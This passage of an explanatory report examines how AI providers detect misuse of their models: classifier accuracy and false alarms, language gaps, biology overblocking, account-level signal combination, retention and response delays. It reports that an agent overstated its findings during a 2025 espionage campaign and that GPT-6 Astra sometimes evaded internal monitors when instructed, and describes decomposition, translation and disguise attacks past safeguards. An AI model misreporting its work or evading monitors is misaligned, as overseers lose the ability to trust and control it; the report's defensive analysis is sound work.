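The successor study, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), reaches a different conclusion about specialised products. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers and also measured speed and price. Its test of plain requests has 1,100 harmful prompts, 300 harmless ones and no borderline cases. In the jailbreak tests, many of the harmless prompts look like jailbreaks but ask for something innocent. The table gives results for five of the systems.

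| System | Type | Plain requests: harmful caught | Plain requests: harmless flagged | Jailbreak tests: harmful caught | Jailbreak tests: harmless flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | – | – |
| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 74.4% | 29.3% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 89.6% | 20.3% | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 15.9% |
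| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 74.0% | 0.0% | 77.7% | 14.4% |

On plain requests, the best specialised products now match the best general models and are several times faster. The products have improved, but the test has also changed, because Waibl and colleagues ran each specialised system only on the job it was built for. On jailbreaks, general models still strike a better balance between catching attacks and leaving harmless prompts alone. Lakera Guard catches the most jailbreaks, but it also flags four out of five harmless prompts. One form of disguise got past nearly every system, and the median system caught less than 12% of the requests that used it.

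Qwen3Guard's false-alarm rate was 0.0%, but the test used only 300 harmless prompts, so the 95% confidence interval runs up to 1.3%. In the example above, a rate of 1.3% would produce 1.3 million false flags instead of 50,000. By the same method, showing that a monitor's rate is below 0.05% would take nearly 7,700 harmless prompts with no false alarms. Waibl and colleagues also did not test real traffic or conversations with several turns.

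Small choices in testing can also change these scores a lot. Qwen3Guard has a middle category for controversial prompts, and it catches 94.9% of harmful prompts if that category counts as harmful but 82.3% if it doesn't. Longer instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by 10 points but lowered GPT-5.2's by between 4 and 8. A Mistral model scored 97% when another Mistral model had written some of the test prompts, and 94% after the researchers had a different model reword them.

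*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested whether monitors tend to raise false alarms or miss harmful content, using about 200 prompts or statements from each of seven existing benchmarks, half of them harmful. Among the small open models, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Their accuracy scores, 54% and 68%, don't show that they err in opposite directions. Dedicated monitors raised fewer false alarms, though several missed more harmful items when the harm fell outside the categories they were designed for.

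All six general models in the study were overconfident. When they gave a 95% chance that a verdict was right, for instance, it was right less than 95% of the time. This overconfidence matters for any provider that treats a classifier's score as a probability. Hu reduced it considerably by rescaling each model's scores, but rescaling does not change any verdicts.

### Errors in different languages

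Accuracy also varies by language, which average scores can hide. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a small, openly available monitor tested on 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. The monitor missed 4.6% of harmful replies in English but 22.2% in Hindi. If those rates held in real use, a harmful reply in Hindi would be almost five times as likely to go undetected as one in English.

Monitors can also flag harmless requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an early design that was trained on translated harmful text but only English harmless text, and so learned to treat non-Latin writing as a danger sign. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Including harmless and harmful examples in every language fixed the problem. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), many monitors still depend heavily on machine translations of English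 safety data, so they may learn little about threats or slang that have no English equivalent.

Benchmarks that test a monitor only in English can overstate how well it protects people who use other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test built around African languages, found that every family of monitors it covered scored highest in English.

The evidence on the models' own refusals is more mixed. *Harm Is Behavioural* cites a 2023 experiment in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe requests into languages with little training data. Translation raised the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. But *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a testing exercise with human judges, found that safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across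 Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. A provider would therefore have to measure each language separately, and for many languages it will have few reviewers who can check the labels.

### Biology, security and the people who work in them

Biology and computer security pose a different problem because harmful and harmless work can involve the same steps. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A monitor that reads only the request may be unable to distinguish these projects from an attempt to make a weapon.

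When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to block almost all biology questions and send them to an older, weaker model. The company calls this a safety margin, meaning that it deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

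In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it, and cut these diversions by about 85%. Ordinary questions about symptoms or lab results now get through far more often. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no recall figure with the announcement, so it is unclear whether the new classifier misses more of this research than the old one did.

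Professional researchers gained much less. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Most of these blocks count as correct under the company's rules, which cover dual-use work whoever asks for it. A classifier could therefore have a measured false positive rate of zero and still block every vaccine researcher. Anthropic's remedy is to verify who users are, and it has opened a programme that gives life scientists more permissive versions of some other Claude models.

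A low average can hide how hard a policy hits one field. If biology made up 1% of traffic and all the refusals fell there, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that one biology question in twenty got refused. (The 1% is invented, since Anthropic does not publish refusal rates by profession.)

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how one reported bypass led to stricter security screening. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone. The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

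Anthropic says the bypass involved only routine defensive work and that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If so, programmers are now interrupted more often to stop something that weaker models would do anyway. The change may still be justified, since the same gap might have led to something worse. But the 99% figure applies to one known technique and is not the classifier's recall against hacking in general.

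### Why Anthropic paused new releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

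Amodei's statement is compatible with the published results (0.05% of traffic refused, one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and no universal jailbreak found in the reward programme for the final system), despite the apparent conflict. Those figures come from a system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amodei was talking about more capable models, which also need protection against misuse for hacking.

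The standard also depends on what a miss would cost. As a rough guide,

expected harm = harmful attempts × share missed × harm per miss

If a new model's help is ten times as dangerous, the provider has to cut the share of misuse attempts it misses to a tenth to keep the expected harm the same. More people may also try to misuse a stronger model, which would raise the expected harm further. A classifier that misses 5% of attempts could be acceptable on a model that mostly repeats textbooks but unacceptable on one that can outperform experts at some biological tasks, as Anthropic believes Fable 5 can.

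The low refusal rate measures how often the system refuses harmless users, so it doesn't contradict any of this. The red-teaming result is more relevant, but it reflects only what a limited number of people found in about 1,700 hours.

Amodei had a political reason to publicise the pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws to slow frontier development and presents Anthropic's recent actions as showing that the company believes in them. Still, the admission is probably sincere, because a company has little to gain from inventing a fault in its own safeguards and delaying products over it.

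It doesn't make clear which type of error was too frequent. In June, Anthropic dealt with uncertain classifiers by widening the safety margin and releasing Fable 5 anyway. This time it held the models back, which suggests that a wider margin would have blocked too much legitimate work or still let too much misuse through.

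## Finding misuse spread over many messages and accounts

A classifier that judged every exchange correctly would still miss some misuse, because sometimes no single exchange is harmful. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers, very likely in Cambodia, who posed as law firms and offered to recover money their victims had already lost to fraud. They mostly asked ChatGPT to translate messages, sometimes adding that a reply should sound like a lawyer. Many honest people make the same requests. These requests looked like fraud only alongside the accounts' other activity, which included making fake attorney registration records and a fake bar association card.

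Other users split up their requests on purpose. A suspected state-sponsored group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 broke its attacks into small technical tasks. Someone looking for a jailbreak may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one works. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites these repeated attempts as an attack that becomes visible only across multiple requests.

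A long project also gives a monitor more chances to catch it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assumes that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would probably need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Suppose 40 of those exchanges are harmful and a monitor catches only 5% of such exchanges. If its misses were independent, the probability of flagging at least one of the 40 would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. In practice the misses are related, because a jailbreak that hides the first question will probably hide the next 39 too. With a false alarm rate of 0.05% per exchange, about 2% of harmless users would also get at least one flag in 40 exchanges, so a provider needs more than one flag to treat an account as suspicious.

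### Adding up weak signals

A conversation-level monitor can reprocess the whole conversation after each message, which takes more computation as the conversation grows, or it can keep a running score that rises with each suspicious exchange. An account-level monitor does the same across an account's conversations. It can also use information that isn't in the messages, such as login times or a link to a banned account.

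One way to combine such signals is the likelihood ratio, which compares how common a signal is among misusers with how common it is among everyone else:

likelihood ratio = P(signal | misuse) ÷ P(signal | harmless)

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, meaning the probability of misuse divided by the probability of no misuse. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

odds after the signals = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

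Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a romance scammer, so the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. A monitor finds four signals in one account, each of which also occurs in honest accounts.

| Signal | Scam accounts with it | Other accounts with it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a scam so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrites one message in dozens of versions | 60% | 6% | 10 | 0.1% |
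| Translates messages that ask for payment | 50% | 2% | 25 | 2.4% |
| Writes as several different people | 40% | 2% | 20 | 33% |
| Connects through a VPN, which hides the user's location | 60% | 10% | 6 | 75% |

Even the strongest signal alone would raise the probability from 0.01% to only 0.25%, while all four together raise it to 75%. That easily justifies a reviewer's time, but a provider that automatically banned every such account would be wrong about one in four.

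Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the monitor can store one number per account and update it when a new signal appears. In base 10, the score here is −4 + 1 + 1.40 + 1.30 + 0.78 = 0.48, which corresponds to odds of about 3 to 1.

### When the signals are not independent

The multiplication works only if the signals are independent within each group. For example, a harmless user who has one signal must not be more likely to have another. Often the signals aren't independent. Suppose half of the honest accounts that translate payment requests also write as several people, because they belong to agencies that answer customers for several shops. For an account that already translates payment requests, the ratio for writing as several people is then 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8 instead of 20, and the final probability drops from 75% to about 11%.

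OpenAI banned a small group of accounts that it thought likely originated in China. The users wrote in Chinese, were mostly active during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs. An ordinary ChatGPT user in mainland China would probably do all three, partly because OpenAI does not offer the service there. The three clues therefore amount to little more than one clue about location and are almost no evidence of bad intent. OpenAI's evidence of intent was the requests themselves, which covered US persons, the locations of federal buildings, face-swapping software and emails that resembled attempts at social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access).

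Repetition can inflate a running score in the same way. If a novelist asks forty questions about one fictional poisoning, the score may count forty pieces of evidence when there is roughly one. A provider could measure how often signals occur together or train a classifier on whole accounts. Both approaches need many confirmed cases, and there may be hardly any for the rarest kinds of misuse.

### Testing monitors on sequences of requests

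A language model can also judge a sequence directly, without anyone assigning a ratio to each signal. In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues (2025) split harmful tasks into harmless-looking steps. The tasks included answering questions, generating images and acting as an agent. The split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

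The researchers then added a small model that assessed each new step together with the earlier ones. With a carefully written prompt, it had a defence success rate of 93%, higher than the reasoning model o3-mini achieved in the same role. It also remained effective when the researchers mixed unrelated requests into the sequence.

The experiment is good evidence that a monitor that is cheap to run can recognise a split task if it receives all the pieces. But a real attacker can send the pieces from different accounts, weeks apart, or to different companies. The 93% figure also does not measure how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary programmers, whose work consists largely of small technical steps.

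### Linking accounts and surveying all of them

If the scammer in the table had used four accounts and shown one signal in each, no account would have reached even 0.3%. Providers therefore look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or nearly identical prompts. These links also matter after a ban. The attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first.

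One operation in OpenAI's February cases involved a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and a customer of the company's API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. The API customer automated chats with targets of a romance scam in Indonesia. People used the ChatGPT accounts to write advertisements, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and produce daily reports that listed how much to take from each victim in a final payment. A few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice, which made the investigators' job easier.

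Links between accounts can also be misleading. Two accounts that share an internet address may belong to conspirators or to two students at the same university. If a monitor flags every account linked to a flagged one, it would flag students across the campus because of one student's account.

All of these methods start with an account or signal that already looks suspicious, whereas Anthropic's Clio starts with the traffic as a whole (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones. A model names and describes each group, and the system combines groups into broader ones, so an analyst can work down from a few large topics to narrow ones without reading the conversations. The system drops groups that contain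 too few people. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to write spam for search engines. No individual conversation broke the rules, but the coordinated pattern did, and Anthropic removed the accounts. The method suits large-scale, repetitive misuse. One person's conversations about a weapons project probably would not form their own group, and a short summary could easily leave out the detail that made them dangerous.

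For individual accounts, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a related method, hierarchical summarisation. A model summarises each interaction, then analyses the account's summaries together for signs of misuse. Anthropic applies this to Claude's use of computers and to possible hacking.

### How Microsoft and Amazon monitor their customers

Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock are cloud services that give businesses access to models from several developers. Both companies have published outlines of their monitoring. The main difference is whether an employee can ever read what a user typed.

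On Azure, classifiers label prompts and replies by type and severity of harm. A second system then scores the customer's pattern of use. Microsoft says this score depends on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, the trend over time and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts, for example, raise the score.

When the system finds signs of abuse, it may select a sample of prompts and replies for review. By default, a language model reviews the sample. Microsoft employees take over uncertain cases and step in when automated review is unavailable. They work on secured computers and need a manager's approval for access. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access, unless the abuse is severe or recurring.

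The customer is often a business, and the person misusing the model may be one of its users. Azure can show the business a list of its potentially abusive users, but Microsoft notes that this relies on the user information the business sends with each request. Without that information, one abusive user is presumably hard to tell apart from thousands of harmless ones.

Microsoft lets customers with very sensitive data apply to switch off storage and human review, but warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. Automated review can continue as requests arrive. If it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask them to turn human review back on.

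*Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes a fully automated system with "no human review of, or access to, user inputs or model outputs". Classifiers label the type of harm and their level of confidence, and the system checks those results for recurring behaviour without storing the text. AWS may share anonymised results with the model's developer. If AWS finds a possible violation, it emails the customer to ask how they use the service, and it may suspend customers who do not reply or will not comply.

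This protects privacy, but it leaves AWS with little to check a customer's explanation against. A security firm and a criminal gang could produce similar counts of hacking flags, and the gang would presumably claim to be a security firm too. On Azure, an employee could look at the prompts. Neither company publishes detection rates, so we don't know how much accuracy AWS gives up.

AWS's description probably no longer holds for every model on Bedrock. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data storage for its most capable models on every platform, with exceptions for some organisations. On Bedrock the stored data stays within AWS, but Anthropic's rules allow approved reviewers to examine flagged content.

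### How long the evidence lasts

A monitor cannot connect messages that the provider has already deleted. Many businesses have agreements for zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or replies after processing a request. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. Anthropic's June rule ended zero retention for many customers who wanted to use Claude Fable 5.

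Thirty days is short compared with the weeks or months Anthropic expects a weapons project to take. If someone spread their questions evenly over three months, the store would hold only about a third of them at any time. Anthropic can keep flagged content for longer, but that helps only if something triggers a flag before the rest is deleted.

Banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses objected to even this much storage, so both companies have designed systems that let software compare requests without letting the provider's staff read them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, describes a version that lets customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends any flags to the customer's staff for review. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from the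 autumn. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention, which leaves no earlier requests to compare with new ones.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI receives only an alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide on enforcement. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the content, for example in an appeal. OpenAI now lists the system among its data controls. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read flagged content.

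Sending flags to the customer makes sense if a thief has stolen a bank employee's password, since the bank knows best what its employees normally do. It would work badly if the customer were the misuser, like the API customer in the romance scam, because the flag would only warn the people responsible. Anthropic offers its system only to eligible organisations, which should reduce that risk. OpenAI can still act on an alert, but may have to do so without seeing the evidence.

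### What investigators add

Investigators can look outside the provider's own traffic. In one of OpenAI's cases, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations". The reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model, as part of an effort involving at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts across scores of platforms.

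OpenAI's staff then searched public sources and found online activity consistent with some of the tactics in the reports, though this does not prove that the same people were behind it. A monitor might well have flagged the refused request, but it could not have found the posts on other platforms or the Chinese models the operation ran on its own computers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. The clusters used different tools and seemed unconnected, but investigators compared their methods and aims and concluded that they belonged to one operation. A search for shared payment details or identical prompts could miss this kind of link.

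The same case shows how hard it can be to judge people's intent from their actions. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys, which security researchers also do. Another attacker broke into and extorted two companies, but also claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to them. A reviewer who saw only proof of those payments might reasonably have cleared the account.

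The attackers also used a victim's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In such cases, the earlier activity on the account came from an innocent customer, so a monitor has to detect the change in behaviour. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) relays Anthropic's description of similar attacks, in which someone used a compromised account or key against the customer who owned it. Anthropic caught several of them only by looking across many requests.

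These cases don't show what share of misuse companies detect. Anthropic states that its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified, and companies can report only the operations they notice. Anthropic's finding of no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models could mean that the safeguards worked, that attackers preferred less guarded models, or that Anthropic missed some attacks. Estimates of the damage are also uncertain, because OpenAI's figures for the scams come mainly from what the scammers typed, which OpenAI could not verify.

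### Anthropic's changing view of offline monitoring

In May 2025, Anthropic described offline monitoring as a way to find jailbreaks that people were using and to measure how often new ones appeared. Offline classifiers can be more accurate than real-time ones because they can take longer and use more computation. But in its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring for chemical and biological weapons because it had not found this monitoring "actionable enough to prioritize".

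This decision seems odd, because Anthropic expects such projects to involve dozens of queries over a long period. Anthropic gave no figures to explain it, but part of the reason may be that such misuse is very rare. Anthropic also thought it unlikely that someone could get substantial help by asking only harmless-looking questions, because it had designed its real-time classifiers to limit that tactic. To find jailbreaks, it relied on paid red teaming and on contractors who search criminal forums.

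The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and the setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped their flags from being recorded. Anthropic therefore had to analyze the transcripts offline, using Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message that people had sent.

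The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search reduced 133 million exchanges to fewer than a hundred transcripts for people to read, so offline monitoring for weapons need not overwhelm reviewers. The search is weaker evidence that no misuse took place, because staff did not read a sample of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 had classified as harmless.

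Anthropic has since moved back towards analysing stored traffic, at least for its most capable models. It introduced the 30-day rule in June, and in September it argued that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it "is not sufficient". The system it announced that month looks for hacking, stolen credentials and attempts to develop biological capabilities.

Anthropic has not announced that it reversed the February decision, and the newer system is compatible with it. In February, Anthropic was discussing offline monitoring mainly as a way to discover jailbreaks, whereas the newer system looks for patterns of misuse across sessions and accounts. Investigations of biological misuse also continued in the meantime, since the September threat report includes cases of it. But Anthropic has not published figures on how much weapons-related misuse its real-time classifiers miss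 and its analysis of stored traffic finds.

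## Automatic responses and how their speed compares with people's

After a monitor flags an exchange or an account, the provider's response can range from cutting off one reply to withdrawing a model from all users. The mildest responses are fast because staff set the triggering score in advance, while harsher ones often wait for a person to decide.

### From a stopped reply to a suspended account

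Stopping a reply is the quickest response. Anthropic's probe averages its score over 16 tokens, which takes about a third of a second at an illustrative speed of 50 tokens a second. The few exchanges that reach the second classifier take some additional time. Someone whose reply is stopped by mistake can reword the question, so most errors cause a delay of a minute or two, although a virologist may run into the same block all day.

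A provider can also make the model more cautious with particular users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this approach for GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI has rated as having "critical" hacking ability. In OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of security work, and the monitors take in more context. OpenAI trained the model to have this adjustable boundary, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI can presumably reverse the restriction by changing the account's rating. But a wrong rating could affect a security tester's work in every conversation, and neither announcement explains what raises the rating or whether the user finds out.

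Claude Fable 5 sends blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. According to Tech Jack Solutions, until 11 June 2026 the classifier weakened answers to flagged requests without telling developers. A hidden downgrade gives attackers less information about what triggers the classifier, but an innocent programmer may rely on a poor answer without knowing it was weakened.

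Tech Jack Solutions also cites an early Anthropic figure that Fable 5 falls back in fewer than 5% of sessions. That upper limit is 100 times the 0.05% of exchanges that Anthropic's weapons classifiers refuse, although the two rates use different units and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects. A provider can tolerate more false alarms when the user still gets some kind of answer.

Slowing an account would mainly hinder people who automate their misuse. An operation that sends two requests a second sends 7,200 an hour, so a cap of 60 an hour would slow it by a factor of 120. Most people chatting with a model would never notice the cap. The provider can lift a cap at any time, but a mistaken one could cripple a business that runs its customer service through the model. An attacker can also get around a cap by using more accounts. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may slow legitimate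 work, but gives no figures.

Pausing is more complicated when the model is working as an agent, carrying out a task through a series of actions such as running programs or sending emails. Its earlier actions have already taken effect, so stopping it halfway could leave a database partly changed. OpenAI runs classifiers that monitor Astra's reasoning and actions and automatically stop potentially unauthorised activity. In ChatGPT or Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), the user may then have to review the action before the task continues, while in the API the task stops.

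OpenAI built this monitor to catch a model that oversteps its instructions, so it makes sense to ask the user to approve the next step. Asking would be a poor check on misuse, because someone planning an attack would just approve it. OpenAI has separate safeguards against hacking by users, and it warns that these can also interrupt legitimate work by mistake, including long-running agent tasks and work that doesn't seem related to security.

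The monitor on agents has another weakness. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. A malicious user might give Astra the same instruction.

An account suspension can take effect as soon as a person or an automatic rule decides on it, and the provider can restore access after an appeal. Until then, the user may lose a tool their work depends on. The decision is especially difficult when an attacker is using a stolen API key because, as Anthropic points out, the activity appears to come from the key's owner. Disabling the key stops the attack but also cuts off the owner's software.

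Retraining a classifier affects every user of the model and can take weeks. The provider can return to the old version, but that reopens the gap the retraining was meant to close.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Many of these responses work within a single conversation or account, but Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case that needed investigators. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

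The attackers, who claimed to work for security firms testing defences, built software that split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, making perhaps four to six decisions per hacking campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter announcement.

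In one stage, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the victim's network, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes choosing what to steal. People contributed only about 4% of the total working time in these two stages using the low estimates, or 5% using the high ones.

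At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported the speed as thousands of requests per second and corrected it a day later. A person can't type several requests per second, but a busy software company might send them that quickly, so speed alone is weak evidence of an attack.

The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them, and notifying victims and the authorities. Claude helped investigators analyse the large amount of data. Some accounts must have lost access before the ten days were over, but Anthropic does not say when it banned the first one. It also does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot work out how long it went undetected.

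The bans ended those accounts' use of Claude, but could not recover stolen data or remove the backdoors the attackers had created in victims' systems. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams. After discovering the attack, the company improved its hacking classifiers and started prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler told Ars Technica in November 2025 that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Other critics complained that the report included no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses that defenders could use to look for the same group. That complaint was fair, and Anthropic's September 2026 threat report includes such indicators for several cases.

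The figure of 80% to 90% is also difficult to check. Anthropic inferred it from request volumes and patterns of activity, and could see only the work that went through Claude. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work, so people had to check its results.

But delay is a problem whatever the exact percentage. The two stages in the examples took Claude 3 to 10 hours in total. Even at 10 hours, an attacker who kept access for ten days could complete both stages more than 20 times in a row.

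### Time to detect, decide and act

The espionage case involved three separate delays:

time that misuse continues = time to detect + time to decide + time to act

When a classifier stops a reply, detection, decision and action all happen within the conversation. In the espionage case, the time to detect is unknown. The decision took at most about ten days for the accounts that Anthropic found in its investigation, and the action was probably fast because a provider can disable an account quickly.

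Anthropic's September 2026 threat report gives several more attack times, which the table lists alongside other delays. The first row is an estimate based on the invented writing speed above. The other rows are published times or are calculated from published dates.

| Event | Time | What the time covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First check on a reply, over 16 tokens | About 0.3 seconds | Detection |
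| An operator in the espionage campaign approves an exploit | 2–10 minutes | The attackers' own review |
| Claude finds and exploits a weakness in the same campaign | 1–4 hours | Attack |
| An attacker turns one stolen token into full control of a victim's cloud systems | About 3 hours | Attack |
| One group attacks about 30 AI companies | About 4 days | Attack |
| Anthropic investigates the espionage campaign | 10 days | Deciding and acting |
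| Fable 5 is offline after a reported jailbreak | 19 days | Repair and talks with the government |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates use a stolen AI key | About 3 weeks | Misuse, with no breakdown of the delay |
| A political hacker runs a campaign on stolen keys | A month | Misuse, with no breakdown of the delay |
| Anthropic's contractor platforms lack weapons classifiers | About 11 months | Mostly detection |

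The longest delay occurred because the contractor platforms recorded no flags for anyone to review, not because reviewers were slow. The Next Web reports a second failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview. The flaw remained exploitable for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. More reviewers would have made little difference in either case unless someone had given them a reason to look.

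Delays matter more when misuse causes harm quickly. Anthropic also found a French advertising company using Claude to supply about 70 fake news websites. The sites carried at least 8,900 articles in some 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic found drew little visible interest from real readers. An investigation lasting several days could still prevent most of the harm from an operation like that, but it would be far too slow for a network intrusion that takes three hours.

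### Repairing a classifier after a jailbreak

A ban stops one user, but the same jailbreak may still work for everyone else. To fix the classifier, the provider first needs examples of the jailbreak. Anthropic has used offline monitoring to find such examples, and its bug bounty lets it monitor and train on participants' attempts. The programme pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and has averaged more than 100 active participants a month.

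A classifier trained on only a few examples might learn to recognise their exact wording. As with the original training data, a language model can generate more examples by applying the same method to other forbidden questions and translating or paraphrasing the results. The provider also needs harmless requests that look similar, or the classifier may learn to block anything with an unusual format.

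After retraining a classifier, staff have to check that the repair works without blocking too many ordinary requests. OpenAI also runs regression tests, which repeat old jailbreaks to check that the safeguards still stop them. For significant changes, Anthropic runs a dedicated bug bounty before it deploys the new system. This testing must add to the repair time, but a classifier released without it could have a worse gap than the old one.

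Anthropic had expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The share of time that users are exposed depends on two things:

share of days exposed = days to repair ÷ days between new jailbreaks

If a new jailbreak appeared every 50 days, for example, Anthropic would have to fix each one within 5 to 10 days to meet that expectation. If each fix took 25 days, a jailbreak would be available half the time.

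In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it knew of no such public jailbreak since it introduced upgraded classifiers in May 2025, which was much better than it had expected. But jailbreaks it learned about privately, through the bug bounty and outside testers, had taken longer to fix than it had hoped. It had fixed all but the most recent, and did not say how long the fixes took.

The same report treats a period when the output classifiers are down and the model answers harmful questions as similar to, but worse than, having a universal jailbreak available. By then, the classifiers had been off on the contractor platforms for months. Anthropic later acknowledged that its February assessment had not considered those platforms. Although only people on those platforms could use this gap, it makes the February record look less reassuring.

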